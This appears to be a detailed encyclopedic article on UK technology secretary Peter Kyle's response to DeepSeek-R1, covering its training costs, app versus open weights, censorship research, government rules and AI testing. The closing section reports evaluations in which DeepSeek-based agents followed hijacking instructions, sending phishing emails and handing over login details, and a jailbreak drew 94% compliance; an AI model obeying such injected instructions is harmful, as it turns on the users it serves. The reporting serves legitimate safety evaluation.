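# Peter Kyle's response to DeepSeek and Chinese frontier AI models

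## Peter Kyle, DeepSeek and the situation in January 2025

Peter Kyle, a British Labour politician, was Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. The post made him responsible for the UK government's policy on artificial intelligence. Within about a week, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Britain. Kyle was then asked whether people should use it, how the government was checking it, and how it affected Britain's position in AI. His short answer to the first question was that people should choose for themselves.

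The name DeepSeek refers both to an app that sends whatever people type to servers in China and to a set of files that anyone can download and run without contacting the company. Much of the argument that followed is hard to understand without separating the two.

### Kyle's post and the action plan

Kyle led the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from 5 July 2024 to 5 September 2025. The department housed the AI Safety Institute, the government's team for testing advanced models, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle then became business secretary. *Peter Kyle sacked, leaving SME late payment law without its champion* (Young, 2026) reported that Andy Burnham sacked him on 20 July 2026, Burnham's first day as prime minister. The new government also disbanded DSIT, and peers challenged the decision within days, according to *House of Lords questions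 Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026).

Kyle launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a week before R1 appeared. He had commissioned it the previous July from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. Kyle's written statement on the plan is in UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). The plan made 50 recommendations. In response, the government promised "AI Growth Zones" with easier planning approval and better access to power, and at least 20 times more "sovereign" computing capacity by 2030. It also promised a new team to get computing power, data and talent to British companies at the frontier of AI. Kyle wrote of a "narrow window" for securing Britain's stake in the technology. The plan publicly committed him to the view that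 a country needs a great deal of computing power to count in AI, shortly before R1 seemed to show that a Chinese company could manage with rather little.

### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024 with 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). V3 has a "mixture-of-experts" design, which saves a lot of computation by using only about 37 billion of those parameters for each fragment of text.

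*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, describes the training. DeepSeek gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic that had checkable answers, and had it write sixteen attempts at each. A program marked each attempt by fixed rules, mainly for whether the answer was right, and nobody graded the reasoning. Each attempt's score was its mark minus the average of the sixteen, divided by the spread of the marks. Training then made high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

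This method alone raised the score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning, so for the finished R1 DeepSeek added training on example answers and further rounds that rewarded helpful and harmless replies. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, and on Codeforces, a programming contest site, it was rated higher than about 96% of human competitors.

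The obvious comparison for R1 was o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released in full the month before. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, puts R1's reasoning on a par with o1's. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) also call the two comparable, with R1 ahead on several benchmarks. That made R1 a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. But its abilities were uneven. DeepSeek acknowledged in its paper that R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and that it was not much better than V3 at software engineering. R1 did best on the kind of problem DeepSeek had trained it on, where a program can check the answer.

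The market took a week to react. On Monday 27 January Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies train their models on, lost about $589 billion in market value. The Guardian's *Experts urge caution over use of Chinese AI DeepSeek* (2025) put the week's loss on the leading US technology index at $1 trillion, and reported that Donald Trump had called the new AI a "wake-up call" for tech firms. Investors reasoned roughly that American companies were spending heavily on chips, data centres and power supply because they believed the best models required it. If DeepSeek could match those models for a few million dollars, much of that spending, a large share of which was going to Nvidia, looked unnecessary.

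### The $5.6 million figure

The "few million dollars" needs some care. The number in circulation was $5.6 million, often attached to R1. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which had been public since December, and it describes V3. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of work by H800 chips (a version that Nvidia made for the Chinese market) and multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That gives $5.576 million. The sum is therefore an estimate of what the computing would have cost to rent, and the same paragraph warns that it leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment is a trial run in which researchers remove or change one component to see what it contributes.)

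The revised version of the R1 paper supplies the missing half, using the same $2 price. Putting the two together gives this:

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
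| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

R1 added only about $294,000 to the cost of V3, the model it was built on, but that figure does not cover everything DeepSeek spent to develop R1. The table leaves out salaries, chip purchases and failed runs. It also leaves out preparatory experiments, mentioned in the R1 paper, on a smaller model with a different type of chip. DeepSeek also benefited indirectly from OpenAI's work. It acknowledges that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add such material on purpose.

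The V3 figure is probably not simply false. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate the computation needed for training from the reported size of the model and its training data. It got about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate is lower than DeepSeek's, at $2.9 million, because it assumes cheaper computing. This only checks that DeepSeek's claims are consistent, since it relies on the company's own description of the model. But it suggests that a single training run could be done at that price without a hidden trick.

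The saving was real but smaller than the headlines implied. *LLMs4All* cites estimates of $50 million to $100 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, making V3 roughly nine to eighteen times cheaper than a model almost two years older. The $5.6 million covered one training run, so it was not comparable with the tens of billions that American companies were spending on building data centres.

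### The app and the open weights

The DeepSeek app sends users' questions to DeepSeek, which runs the model on its own computers and sends back the answers. Under its privacy policy, which the Guardian quoted, the company stores the personal information it collects "on secure servers located in the People's Republic of China" and may use data to "comply with our legal obligations". Those obligations are a concern because China's national intelligence law requires all enterprises, organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence efforts".

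Together, the policy and the law give the Chinese state a legal way to obtain whatever British users type, but they do not establish that it has ever done so. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, thought it reasonable to assume that the data could be shared with the state, though this was his assumption rather than a finding. He saw no harm in asking the app about Liverpool football club or the Roman empire, but would put nothing private into it. However, people do use chatbots for private material, such as personal papers and the minutes of work meetings.

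DeepSeek also published R1's open weights, the model's trained parameters, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it. A university that does this sends DeepSeek no data, and can disconnect the server from the internet to be sure. The intelligence law still binds DeepSeek, but the company has no record of the university's conversations with the model to hand over.

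Few people can run the full model at home, because at one byte per parameter its weights take up some 670 gigabytes, far more than a laptop can hold in memory. DeepSeek also published smaller models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. People can also use R1 through a third party that hosts it, but their text then goes to that company, and they have to decide whether to trust it.

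Running R1 outside DeepSeek's servers has drawbacks, too. According to the R1 paper, the model alone has a moderate level of safety, comparable to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and reaches a higher standard only with a separate "risk control system". Someone who downloads only the weights does not get that system. The paper also warns that further training by outsiders could weaken the model's built-in protections.

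R1's censorship also persists outside China. Naseh and colleagues found that the model avoided politically sensitive questions even when run privately, which they believe is the first known case of its kind. To separate this from ordinary safety refusals, they collected questions about Chinese politics from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, removed any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe or harmful, and kept those on which R1 still gave a censored reply, leaving about 10,030 English prompts. This filtering mattered because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused around 83% of an existing set of 1,156 sensitive prompts about China. Since they kept only prompts that R1 censored, the total shows that the behaviour is broad, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

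Outright refusals made up under 3% of the censored replies. In the rest, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and produced a stock passage favourable to the Chinese government. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on heavily censored topics, sensitive terms often appeared in R1's reasoning but not in its final answer, so a user who read only the answer could not notice the omission.

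People have asked both DeepSeek's app and its downloadable model about Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops killed pro-democracy protesters in 1989. Azeem Azhar, an AI expert, asked the app, which sends questions to DeepSeek's servers, about the events there. The reply began by declining to give details, on the grounds that the topic was "highly sensitive and often censored in many countries, including China". It then described a violent crackdown that killed hundreds or possibly thousands of people. Naseh and colleagues asked the downloadable model to discuss the square's historical significance. The answer began "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" and included no history.

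In this pair, the app was the more forthcoming version despite its exposure to Chinese law. This is weak evidence, because the wording of the questions differed, a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and other people found that the app would not discuss the massacre. Both versions called Taiwan an "inalienable" part of China. Moving R1 to a British server changes where the user's words go but does not by itself change what the model leaves out. Kyle's complaint that the model had censorship built into it therefore applies to both versions, while the worry about data in China applies only to the app.

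### The TikTok precedent

The British government already had a policy for a popular Chinese-owned app that worried its security advisers. In 2023, after a security review prompted by concerns about TikTok's Beijing-based owner, ByteDance, Rishi Sunak's government banned the app from official devices but left the public free to use it. Labour kept this policy, and in February 2025 it opened a government TikTok account, with videos about renewing passports and the government's "Plan for Change". LBC's *TikTok ban ‘on official devices remains’ as Government launches account* (2025) reported Downing Street's explanation that the ban was still in place and that security teams could grant exemptions case by case to people who needed the app for work.

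In January 2025, Kyle told the Guardian that TikTok was a "desirable product" but voiced concern about its ownership and use of data. Both remarks fit the policy he had inherited, under which an app can be too risky for a civil servant's phone while everyone else is free to choose whether to use it.

The TikTok precedent works well for the DeepSeek app but badly for the model. A chatbot arguably calls for more caution than a video service, since people paste whole documents into it. But unlike R1, TikTok has no downloadable version that runs without ByteDance, so restricting the app deals with the product. If ministers had copied the TikTok rule and barred the DeepSeek app from official phones, R1 could still have run on a server in Whitehall. No data would have gone to China, but the model would still not have answered questions about Tiananmen.

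## What Kyle told people about using DeepSeek

In an interview with the British current-affairs podcast The News Agents on 28 January 2025, the day after Nvidia's shares fell, Kyle said that people should make their own choices about using DeepSeek. Accounts of the interview differ on whether he also warned them against it.

### The interview of 28 January

*DeepSeek*, Walters, Maitlis and Goodall's write-up of the interview for the podcast's website, quotes Kyle as saying that people "need to make their own choices about this right now", since the government had not yet been able to "fully understand it". He called this "a good reason to warn against it".

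The Guardian's version of the same answer made Kyle sound rather more relaxed. It omitted that last clause, with an ellipsis between "fully understand it" and his remark about censorship. It also kept a sentence that the podcast's write-up left out: "But of course, people are going to be curious about this."

The two versions are compatible, because the ellipsis marks a cut exactly where the podcast's version has the warning. Kyle probably gave the warning, since the podcast's staff were quoting their own interview. But it is odd to say both that people should choose and that there is good reason to warn them against using DeepSeek, and he may have been thinking aloud rather than delivering an agreed line.

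Kyle did not ask anyone to avoid the app, and he announced no restriction on it. He mentioned how little time the government had had to assess it, which suggests that he left the choice to the public because he had no assessment to offer, rather than because he believed on principle that adults should pick their own software. His phrase "right now" implied that an assessment might follow.

He also said that he had not downloaded DeepSeek and did not plan to. An app that leaks data poses a greater risk to a cabinet minister than to most people, so his choice was not quite the same as advising the public to avoid it. Still, listeners could reasonably take the technology secretary's decision not to install the country's most popular free app as a warning.

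The risk he named is more puzzling. Kyle told people they could use DeepSeek but warned that it had censorship built into it and lacked "the kind of freedoms you would expect from other models". He was right, but the censorship mostly affects people who ask about Chinese politics. The more pressing risk is what happens to a bank statement or medical letter that someone pastes into the chat, because far more users have a stake in that. Kyle did not mention it in either version of the answer.

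### How the line settled

The government's standard line was that using DeepSeek was a "personal choice" for citizens. The Guardian reported on 28 January that this was the official position, and that officials were monitoring any national security threat to data and would not hesitate to act. On 31 January the AI minister, Feryal Clark, repeated the phrase in a Bloomberg interview carried by Claims Journal. She advised anyone downloading the app to be "alert to the potential risks" and to know how their data would be used, and said she would not be downloading it either.

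Clark's version was better than Kyle's in that she mentioned data, but it left a lot to the user. A diligent user could learn from DeepSeek's privacy policy that the company kept personal information in China, but could not find out who would read it there. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, noted in *deepseek initial advice* (2025) that DeepSeek, unlike TikTok, had no privacy policy specific to the UK.

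According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, officials were privately asking companies to be careful about what they shared with DeepSeek and other Chinese AI apps, because the Chinese state might gain access to it. Bloomberg did not say how many companies officials had approached. If the report is right, the government gave businesses a clearer reason for caution than Clark gave the public that week. Diplomacy may partly explain the difference, since Keir Starmer's government was trying to reset relations with China to help economic growth, but that is a guess.

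LBC's *DeepSeek usage a 'personal choice' for public, Government says* (2025) quotes a DSIT statement from 17 February. "The use of DeepSeek is a personal choice for members of the public," a spokesperson said, adding that new AI tools "must have security built in from the outset to keep user data safe". The spokesperson did not say whether DeepSeek met that standard. The statement omitted Kyle's "right now" and Clark's advice to find out how the app used data. In just under three weeks a provisional answer had become a standing one, and DSIT gave no sign that it understood the product any better than Kyle had in January.

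### What other countries did

DSIT was answering a question about Britain's stance after South Korea paused new downloads of the app over privacy concerns. South Korea also restricted DeepSeek on government computers that month, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Italy's privacy regulator had blocked the app by the end of January.

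Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices. Stephanie Foster, head of its Department of Home Affairs, determined that DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable level of security risk to the Australian Government". Her directive, which Dawn's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI on govt devices* (2025) quotes, told government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and mobile devices, and to prevent anyone from accessing or installing them again. Taiwan also banned DeepSeek from government devices.

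| Country, early 2025 | Members of the public | Government staff |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Free to use the app, with advice to be careful | Approved AI tools only, with no general ban on DeepSeek by name |
| Australia | Free to use the app, with advice to be careful | Ban on government systems and devices |
| United States | Free to use the app, though legislators proposed bans | Pentagon restricted access |
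| South Korea | Pause on new downloads | Restrictions on government computers |
| Italy | Regulator's block on the app | Same block |

Kyle's advice to the public was much like Australia's, though it looks permissive compared with Italy's block and South Korea's pause. The comparison with Italy is slightly unfair to him, because Italy's data-protection regulator blocked the app, and the British equivalent, the Information Commissioner's Office, is independent of ministers. Kyle could have spoken more sharply, but he could not simply have announced a block like Italy's. Blocking the app in any of these countries would also have left R1's open weights available to download.

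### The argument over personal choice

Of the experts the Guardian consulted, Michael Wooldridge took the position closest to Kyle's. He also left the decision to users, but advised them to keep private material out of the app. Kyle could have given the same advice without further study of the model.

Wendy Hall, who sat on a United Nations panel of AI advisers, was more worried about what the chatbot tells people. She considered misinformation the biggest problem with generative AI, and said that a Chinese company handling information has to follow its government's rules on what it may say. Kyle had acknowledged this when he mentioned censorship. Her point is still a problem for a policy of personal choice, because people can only allow for a slant they notice, and R1 often leaves things out without any sign of the omission.

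Ross Burley went further, saying "We should be alarmed." Burley co-founded the Centre for Information Resilience, which the British and American governments partly fund. He feared that DeepSeek, if unchecked, could "feed disinformation campaigns, erode public trust and entrench authoritarian narratives within our democracies". If he is right, using DeepSeek shouldn't be treated as a personal choice, since much of the harm would fall on people who never installed the app. However, he cited Beijing's past use of technology for surveillance and coercion as evidence, and gave no example involving DeepSeek. Restricting the app also seems unlikely to stop a propagandist, who could run the downloadable model or use another company's.

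The case for letting adults choose whether to use DeepSeek is fairly strong when the information they share is their own. Someone who asks about the Roman empire gives away very little, and can keep the risk low by sticking to such questions. Using DeepSeek also had a real benefit. The University of Oxford judged in *DeepSeek AI*, guidance for its own AI users, that R1 was probably the best freely available model for some tasks. It encouraged people to try new models and urged more caution with sensitive data, which is roughly Wooldridge's position.

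Two remarks, neither made in Kyle's defence, also count against singling out one chatbot for its slant. Jisc's adviser noted that all generative AI tools reflect their creators' views to some degree, and that search results and social media feeds are far from neutral. An interviewee in the Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* objected that people were "uniquely sceptical of a Chinese company" while American firms such as OpenAI also made claims without evidence. These remarks do less to settle the worry about data, because DeepSeek's duty to assist Chinese intelligence comes from a specific law and would remain even if everyone became equally sceptical of OpenAI.

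Personal choice works much less well when the information belongs to somebody else, because an employee who pastes a client's file into the app is choosing on the client's behalf. Employers saw this quickly, and by the end of January hundreds of companies, including law firms, had stopped their staff from using DeepSeek's tools. Bill Conner, chief executive of the software firm Jitterbit and a former security adviser to the British and American governments, told the Press Association that DeepSeek was "a clear risk for any enterprise" that valued privacy and security. He wanted companies to find out for themselves where their data went.

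Some people may also encounter DeepSeek without choosing to. In February 2025, Stewart's *UK 'behind on national security'* reported that the Chinese carmakers BYD, Geely and Great Wall had announced that they would build DeepSeek's AI into their vehicles. Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute, a think tank, thought this could give spies another way to collect information about British officials, though he cited no case of it happening. Advice about downloading DeepSeek does not help passengers in these cars, because they have not downloaded anything.

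### The separate rule for officials

The government never told officials, who handle other people's information, to make their own choices about using DeepSeek. Opposition politicians wanted an explicit ban. Alicia Kearns, the Conservative shadow national security minister, asked the Home Office on 3 February whether it had considered one for its staff. In UK Parliament's *Home Office* (2025), the minister Diana Johnson replied that the government had a "robust set of security policies" and kept them under constant review.

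The Cabinet Office received a broader question on the same day, about banning DeepSeek from government devices and buildings and for government employees. Its minister Abena Oppong-Asare replied on 11 February in much the same words, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025). She added that, under existing guidance, staff should use only "corporately assured" AI tools to process government information. These are tools that a department has checked and approved for official use.

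This reply had some substance, although it did not answer the question about a ban. Under the British rule, no tool may be used for official information until somebody approves it. DeepSeek is therefore excluded by default, and ministers do not have to criticise a Chinese company, whereas Australia banned DeepSeek by name. The British rule also covers new and unfamiliar chatbots, which a ban on DeepSeek would not.

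In her answer of 3 March to an MP's question about the Australian ban, also under *Government Departments* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, Oppong-Asare described a further rule that security and technology teams must approve any app before staff download it to a government device. But neither rule, as she described them, clearly forbids a civil servant from opening DeepSeek's website in a browser and asking about something unconnected with work, because that involves no government information and no downloaded app. Departments may well block the site by other means, but Oppong-Asare's answers did not explicitly cover web services, as the Australian directive did.

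The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to more than 20 million people, barred DeepSeek from its own devices in May 2025. *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools* (Trendall, 2025) reports that the department did so while relaxing its wider policy on AI. Since 2024 it had forbidden staff to use any public chatbot for work. The new policy allowed them to use AI tools they could reach on DWP devices, subject to conditions, but added: "Users must not attempt to access DeepSeek AI on DWP devices." The policy applied to contractors and consultants as well as employees.

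According to Trendall, DWP was apparently the first department to prohibit DeepSeek explicitly. The timing makes sense because the department had no need to single out one chatbot while it banned all public ones, but had to list the exception once it let staff use online tools more freely. When a sister publication of Trendall's outlet asked about the choice, a DWP spokesperson said only that the department was "restricting some capabilities to ensure safe use".

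A year later, the Department for Business and Trade took a different approach. On 9 June 2026, Kate Dearden, a junior minister there, answered a parliamentary question about whether its ministers, special advisers and officials could use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek or Grok in their official duties. She said the department supplied approved tools such as Microsoft Copilot and its own DBT Assist. Public chatbots, including all five in the question, were "not routinely permitted", according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2026). Anyone who wanted to use one had to go through the department's approval process.

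Kyle was still in charge of that department, which he led until 20 July. Dearden gave the answer, so it is not a new statement of Kyle's views on DeepSeek. But it means that Kyle, who had told the public to choose for themselves, later ran a department where staff could not make that choice and where the same rule applied to DeepSeek and ChatGPT.

### The American order of October 2026

The United States went much further with its own officials. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued an order against DeepSeek dated 24 July 2026, four days after Kyle lost his job, and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it on 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they already have. It also covers "third-party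 products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies can request exceptions, and their national security systems are exempt.

Farrell (2026), in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*, noted that the US Commerce Department had already banned DeepSeek from government devices in 2025 and that the Navy had told its members not to use it. The new order replaced piecemeal decisions with a single rule for civilian agencies under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reported that the order also applies to contractors and subcontractors serving federal agencies.

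Much of DHS's reasoning concerns DeepSeek's hosted service. In passages that Woollacott quotes, the department warned that DeepSeek collects personal information when people open accounts, may track users, and may transfer sensitive data to China when officials type it into a prompt. DHS limited the point about accounts to "DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models", so it evidently knew that other people host them too. It also worried that the models themselves might contain malware or security weaknesses. That concern, unlike the first, could justify removing a product that runs DeepSeek's model on an American server and sends nothing to China. But DHS described it as a risk, and the flaws that Woollacott reports as actual findings were in DeepSeek's iPhone app, not in the model's weights.

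Chan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of "overstretching of the concept of national security".

The order does not stop American individuals or private businesses from using DeepSeek, the Korea Times noted, so Washington's position on private use in late 2026 was still close to Kyle's in January 2025. The two governments differ over what their own staff may use. A British department could in principle approve a product built on R1's open weights after checking that it sends no data to China, whereas an American civilian agency would need an exception.

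Britain does not appear to have followed with a government-wide ban, and none had come to light by early December 2026. The latest known British rule is Dearden's answer of June, in which she cited the government's general AI framework and playbook. She mentioned no ban on DeepSeek, which would have been the obvious thing to cite if one had existed. She answered four months before the American order became public, so her answer does not show how ministers reacted to it. By the time the order became public, responsibility had also moved. *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* (Jones, 2026) reported that Jonathan Reynolds had succeeded Kyle as business secretary, with science added to the job.

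## What security and data-protection checks Kyle described

Kyle told people to make their own choices because the government had not had time to understand DeepSeek, but he said very little about how it would do so. According to Walters and colleagues, he would not say in the News Agents interview whether Britain was specifically investigating DeepSeek, but stressed that the government looked into such technological advances as "routine". In their account, he did not say who would carry out this work, what they would look for or when they would finish.

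The Guardian later wrote that Kyle had confirmed that officials would scrutinise DeepSeek's national security implications, but its own report from the day of the interview does not support this. That report attributed the monitoring of "any national security threat to data" to officials, and quoted Kyle separately on choice, censorship and people's curiosity. The later article probably merged the two. Kyle may also have said it in a part of the interview that neither outlet printed, since both printed only extracts. But no original source for the confirmation has been found, so it is safer to attribute the promise of scrutiny to the officials.

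Feryal Clark also said that week that Britain would monitor developments around the model. Her government was then about to submit a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security to a European standards body. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the code had long been planned and was unrelated to DeepSeek.

### Who could check what

Three British bodies could have examined DeepSeek, but a clean result from any one of them would have done little to address the concerns of the other two.

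| Body | What it examines | What it could find out about DeepSeek | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Cyber security of a technology | Whether the app sends data unprotected or has flaws that attackers can use | Who reads the data once it reaches China |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Whether R1 could help someone attack a network or make a weapon, and how easily its refusals fail | Whether the app handles personal data lawfully |
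| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Compliance with data-protection law | Whether DeepSeek has a legal ground for using people's data and tells them enough about it | Whether the model is dangerous |

Only AISI belonged to Kyle's department. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the ICO is independent of ministers. That may be one reason Kyle later said much more about AISI's work than about that of the NCSC or the ICO, although most people who installed the app probably had more reason to care about those two bodies' work.

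### The data-protection check

Kyle named no data-protection assessment of DeepSeek in the published accounts of his January interview or in his Munich speech the following month, and he is not known to have named one elsewhere. The ICO did take action, but slowly.

It had issued a caution about transparency and users' rights by 29 January, according to a LexisNexis news item of that date. The item also noted that DeepSeek kept users' information indefinitely, and that its privacy notice mentioned neither European data-protection law nor any "lawful basis" for using the data. British law also requires a company to have a lawful basis, meaning a legal ground such as consent, before it processes personal information.

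Two days later, someone made a freedom-of-information request for copies of the ICO's questions to DeepSeek. The request covered the lawful basis for training AI on personal data, and data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation sets out the risks its use of data poses to people and how it will reduce them. The ICO (2025) replied on 19 February that it held no such documents, because it had not contacted DeepSeek on either subject at the time of the request. This does not rule out a letter about something else, or one sent in February.

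By 24 February, the ICO had asked DeepSeek to explain how it protected the data of UK residents, Hersey (2025) reported in *DeepSeek under scrutiny by UK privacy watchdog over data concerns*. Decision Marketing's *ICO seeks answers from DeepSeek as privacy fears grow* quoted the regulator as saying it had "written to DeepSeek, requesting information on its approach to data protection for UK residents". Both outlets called this an investigation, but the spokesperson's quoted words describe only a request for information and a general promise to act against organisations that fail to meet their obligations.

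The check most relevant to ordinary users' concerns became public about four weeks after DeepSeek's app topped the British download chart. By then, regulators in France, Germany and Ireland had questioned the company.

### The Foreign Office answer

On 28 January, the day of Kyle's interview, Lord Alton of Liverpool, a member of the House of Lords, asked the government what assessment it had made of DeepSeek's links with the Chinese Communist Party, the implications of its censorship for British interests, and its potential for military use and political interference. He posted the reply on his website as *CHINA & TIBET* (2025).

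Baroness Chapman answered for the Foreign Office on 10 February. In her reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she repeated the "personal choice" line and told the public to be "alive to the risks that come with any new AI model", including by reading the NCSC's advice. She said anything people entered into the model would go to China and so come under Chinese law. On the checks, she said the government could not comment on individual cases but that the NCSC "is able to assess technologies".

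In that last phrase, Chapman described what the NCSC was able to do but did not say whether it had done so for DeepSeek. She gave no finding on party links or military use. On censorship, she said only in general terms that Britain supports free expression and expects companies to be transparent about their models.

Her statement about data was more direct than any of Kyle's in the published accounts of his interview, but it was slightly wrong. It was true of the DeepSeek app but not of a privately run copy of R1, and she used the word "model", which covers both. Her answer would have misled a company deciding whether it could safely use the open weights.

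### The instruction at Munich

Kyle came closest to describing a check in his *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* on 14 February. He announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said its scientists were studying whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and how it might undermine human control. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory to assess the military uses of AI's scientific abilities.

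Kyle said American companies had taken the lead in treating security risks seriously, but Britain needed to scrutinise every model. He had therefore told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly.

Kyle did not say that AISI had tested DeepSeek or would do so. He mentioned the company only once, near the start, as an example of how suddenly innovation can arrive. Still, R1 was the obvious case of an open model from outside America, and he very likely had it in mind.

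Kyle's instruction to AISI also left out built-in censorship, the one fault he had found with DeepSeek in January. In Munich he said that the institute's scientists "are not looking into freedom of speech" and do not decide what counts as bias, so AISI could follow his instruction fully without asking R1 about Tiananmen Square. His list of the institute's subjects did not include personal data either.

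Kyle also did not say what would happen if a model tested badly. Officials had promised in January that they would not hesitate to act if threats emerged, but Kyle told his Munich audience that the testing was "not a barrier to market access". Both statements could be true, since the government could act under other powers, but AISI's tests were evidently not meant as a requirement that DeepSeek had to meet. Few models would have met a strict requirement anyway. Kyle said that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards.

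Twelve days later, Lord Vallance, the science minister, answered a question about what assessment the government had made of the risk that DeepSeek posed to national security. His one-sentence answer, in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2025), said that AISI tests advanced systems, wherever they come from and whether open or closed, to assess any security risks. He gave no assessment of DeepSeek itself. AISI may have had a result that he would not disclose, or it may not have tested the model at all.

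### Secrecy and personal choice

Kyle gave no reasons in the speech for keeping such results private, though decent ones exist. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards can help others do the same. Publication can also show hostile states what British agencies can detect. American companies may grant early access to their models only if the government keeps its findings private, but that reason hardly applied to DeepSeek, which had put R1's weights online for anyone to test.

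But the government was also telling people to judge the risk for themselves. They needed facts to do that, and the body with the technical skill to supply some of them had just been told to share its results only with allies. A short public summary that left out the attack methods would have avoided most of the danger.

However, AISI's results would have helped ordinary users less than this suggests. Knowing whether R1 can help a chemist make a nerve agent doesn't help someone decide whether to paste a payslip into the app. To decide that, users needed to know how securely the app sent their data and whether DeepSeek used it lawfully, which were matters for the NCSC and the ICO. Secrecy about AISI's tests mattered more to British companies considering building products on R1, because a weak model can do serious damage once a company connects it to its email and files.

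### What the Americans published

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, published this kind of information on 30 September 2025, after Kyle had moved to the business department. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), some of them private. The main results are in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI.

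DeepSeek's models did poorly in CAISI's security tests. In one set, CAISI used models as agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling email, and exposed them to malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions. Some sent phishing emails or handed over the user's login details, all in a simulated environment. CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

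DeepSeek's models were also less capable, especially in software engineering and cyber security. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, while GPT-5 scored 74%. Despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (Axios, 2025) reports that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach the same results.

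Unlike AISI under Kyle's instruction, CAISI tested for political slant. It found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. On one dataset, according to Ticong, V3.1 followed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The American rate was low, and V3.1's English rate was only about double it.

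CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloadable weights on its own machines, so its evaluation doesn't show how the DeepSeek app stores or shares what people type, a limit that matters a great deal for Kyle's advice. The comparison may also have been somewhat uneven. Ticong writes that CAISI ran all the models this way, but that can hardly be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are private. If CAISI reached those models through their makers' services, the makers' extra filters may have blocked some attacks, while DeepSeek's models ran without the separate risk control system that the company describes in its R1 paper. The 94% figure is therefore a fair warning to firms that download the weights, but it may overstate how vulnerable the app is.

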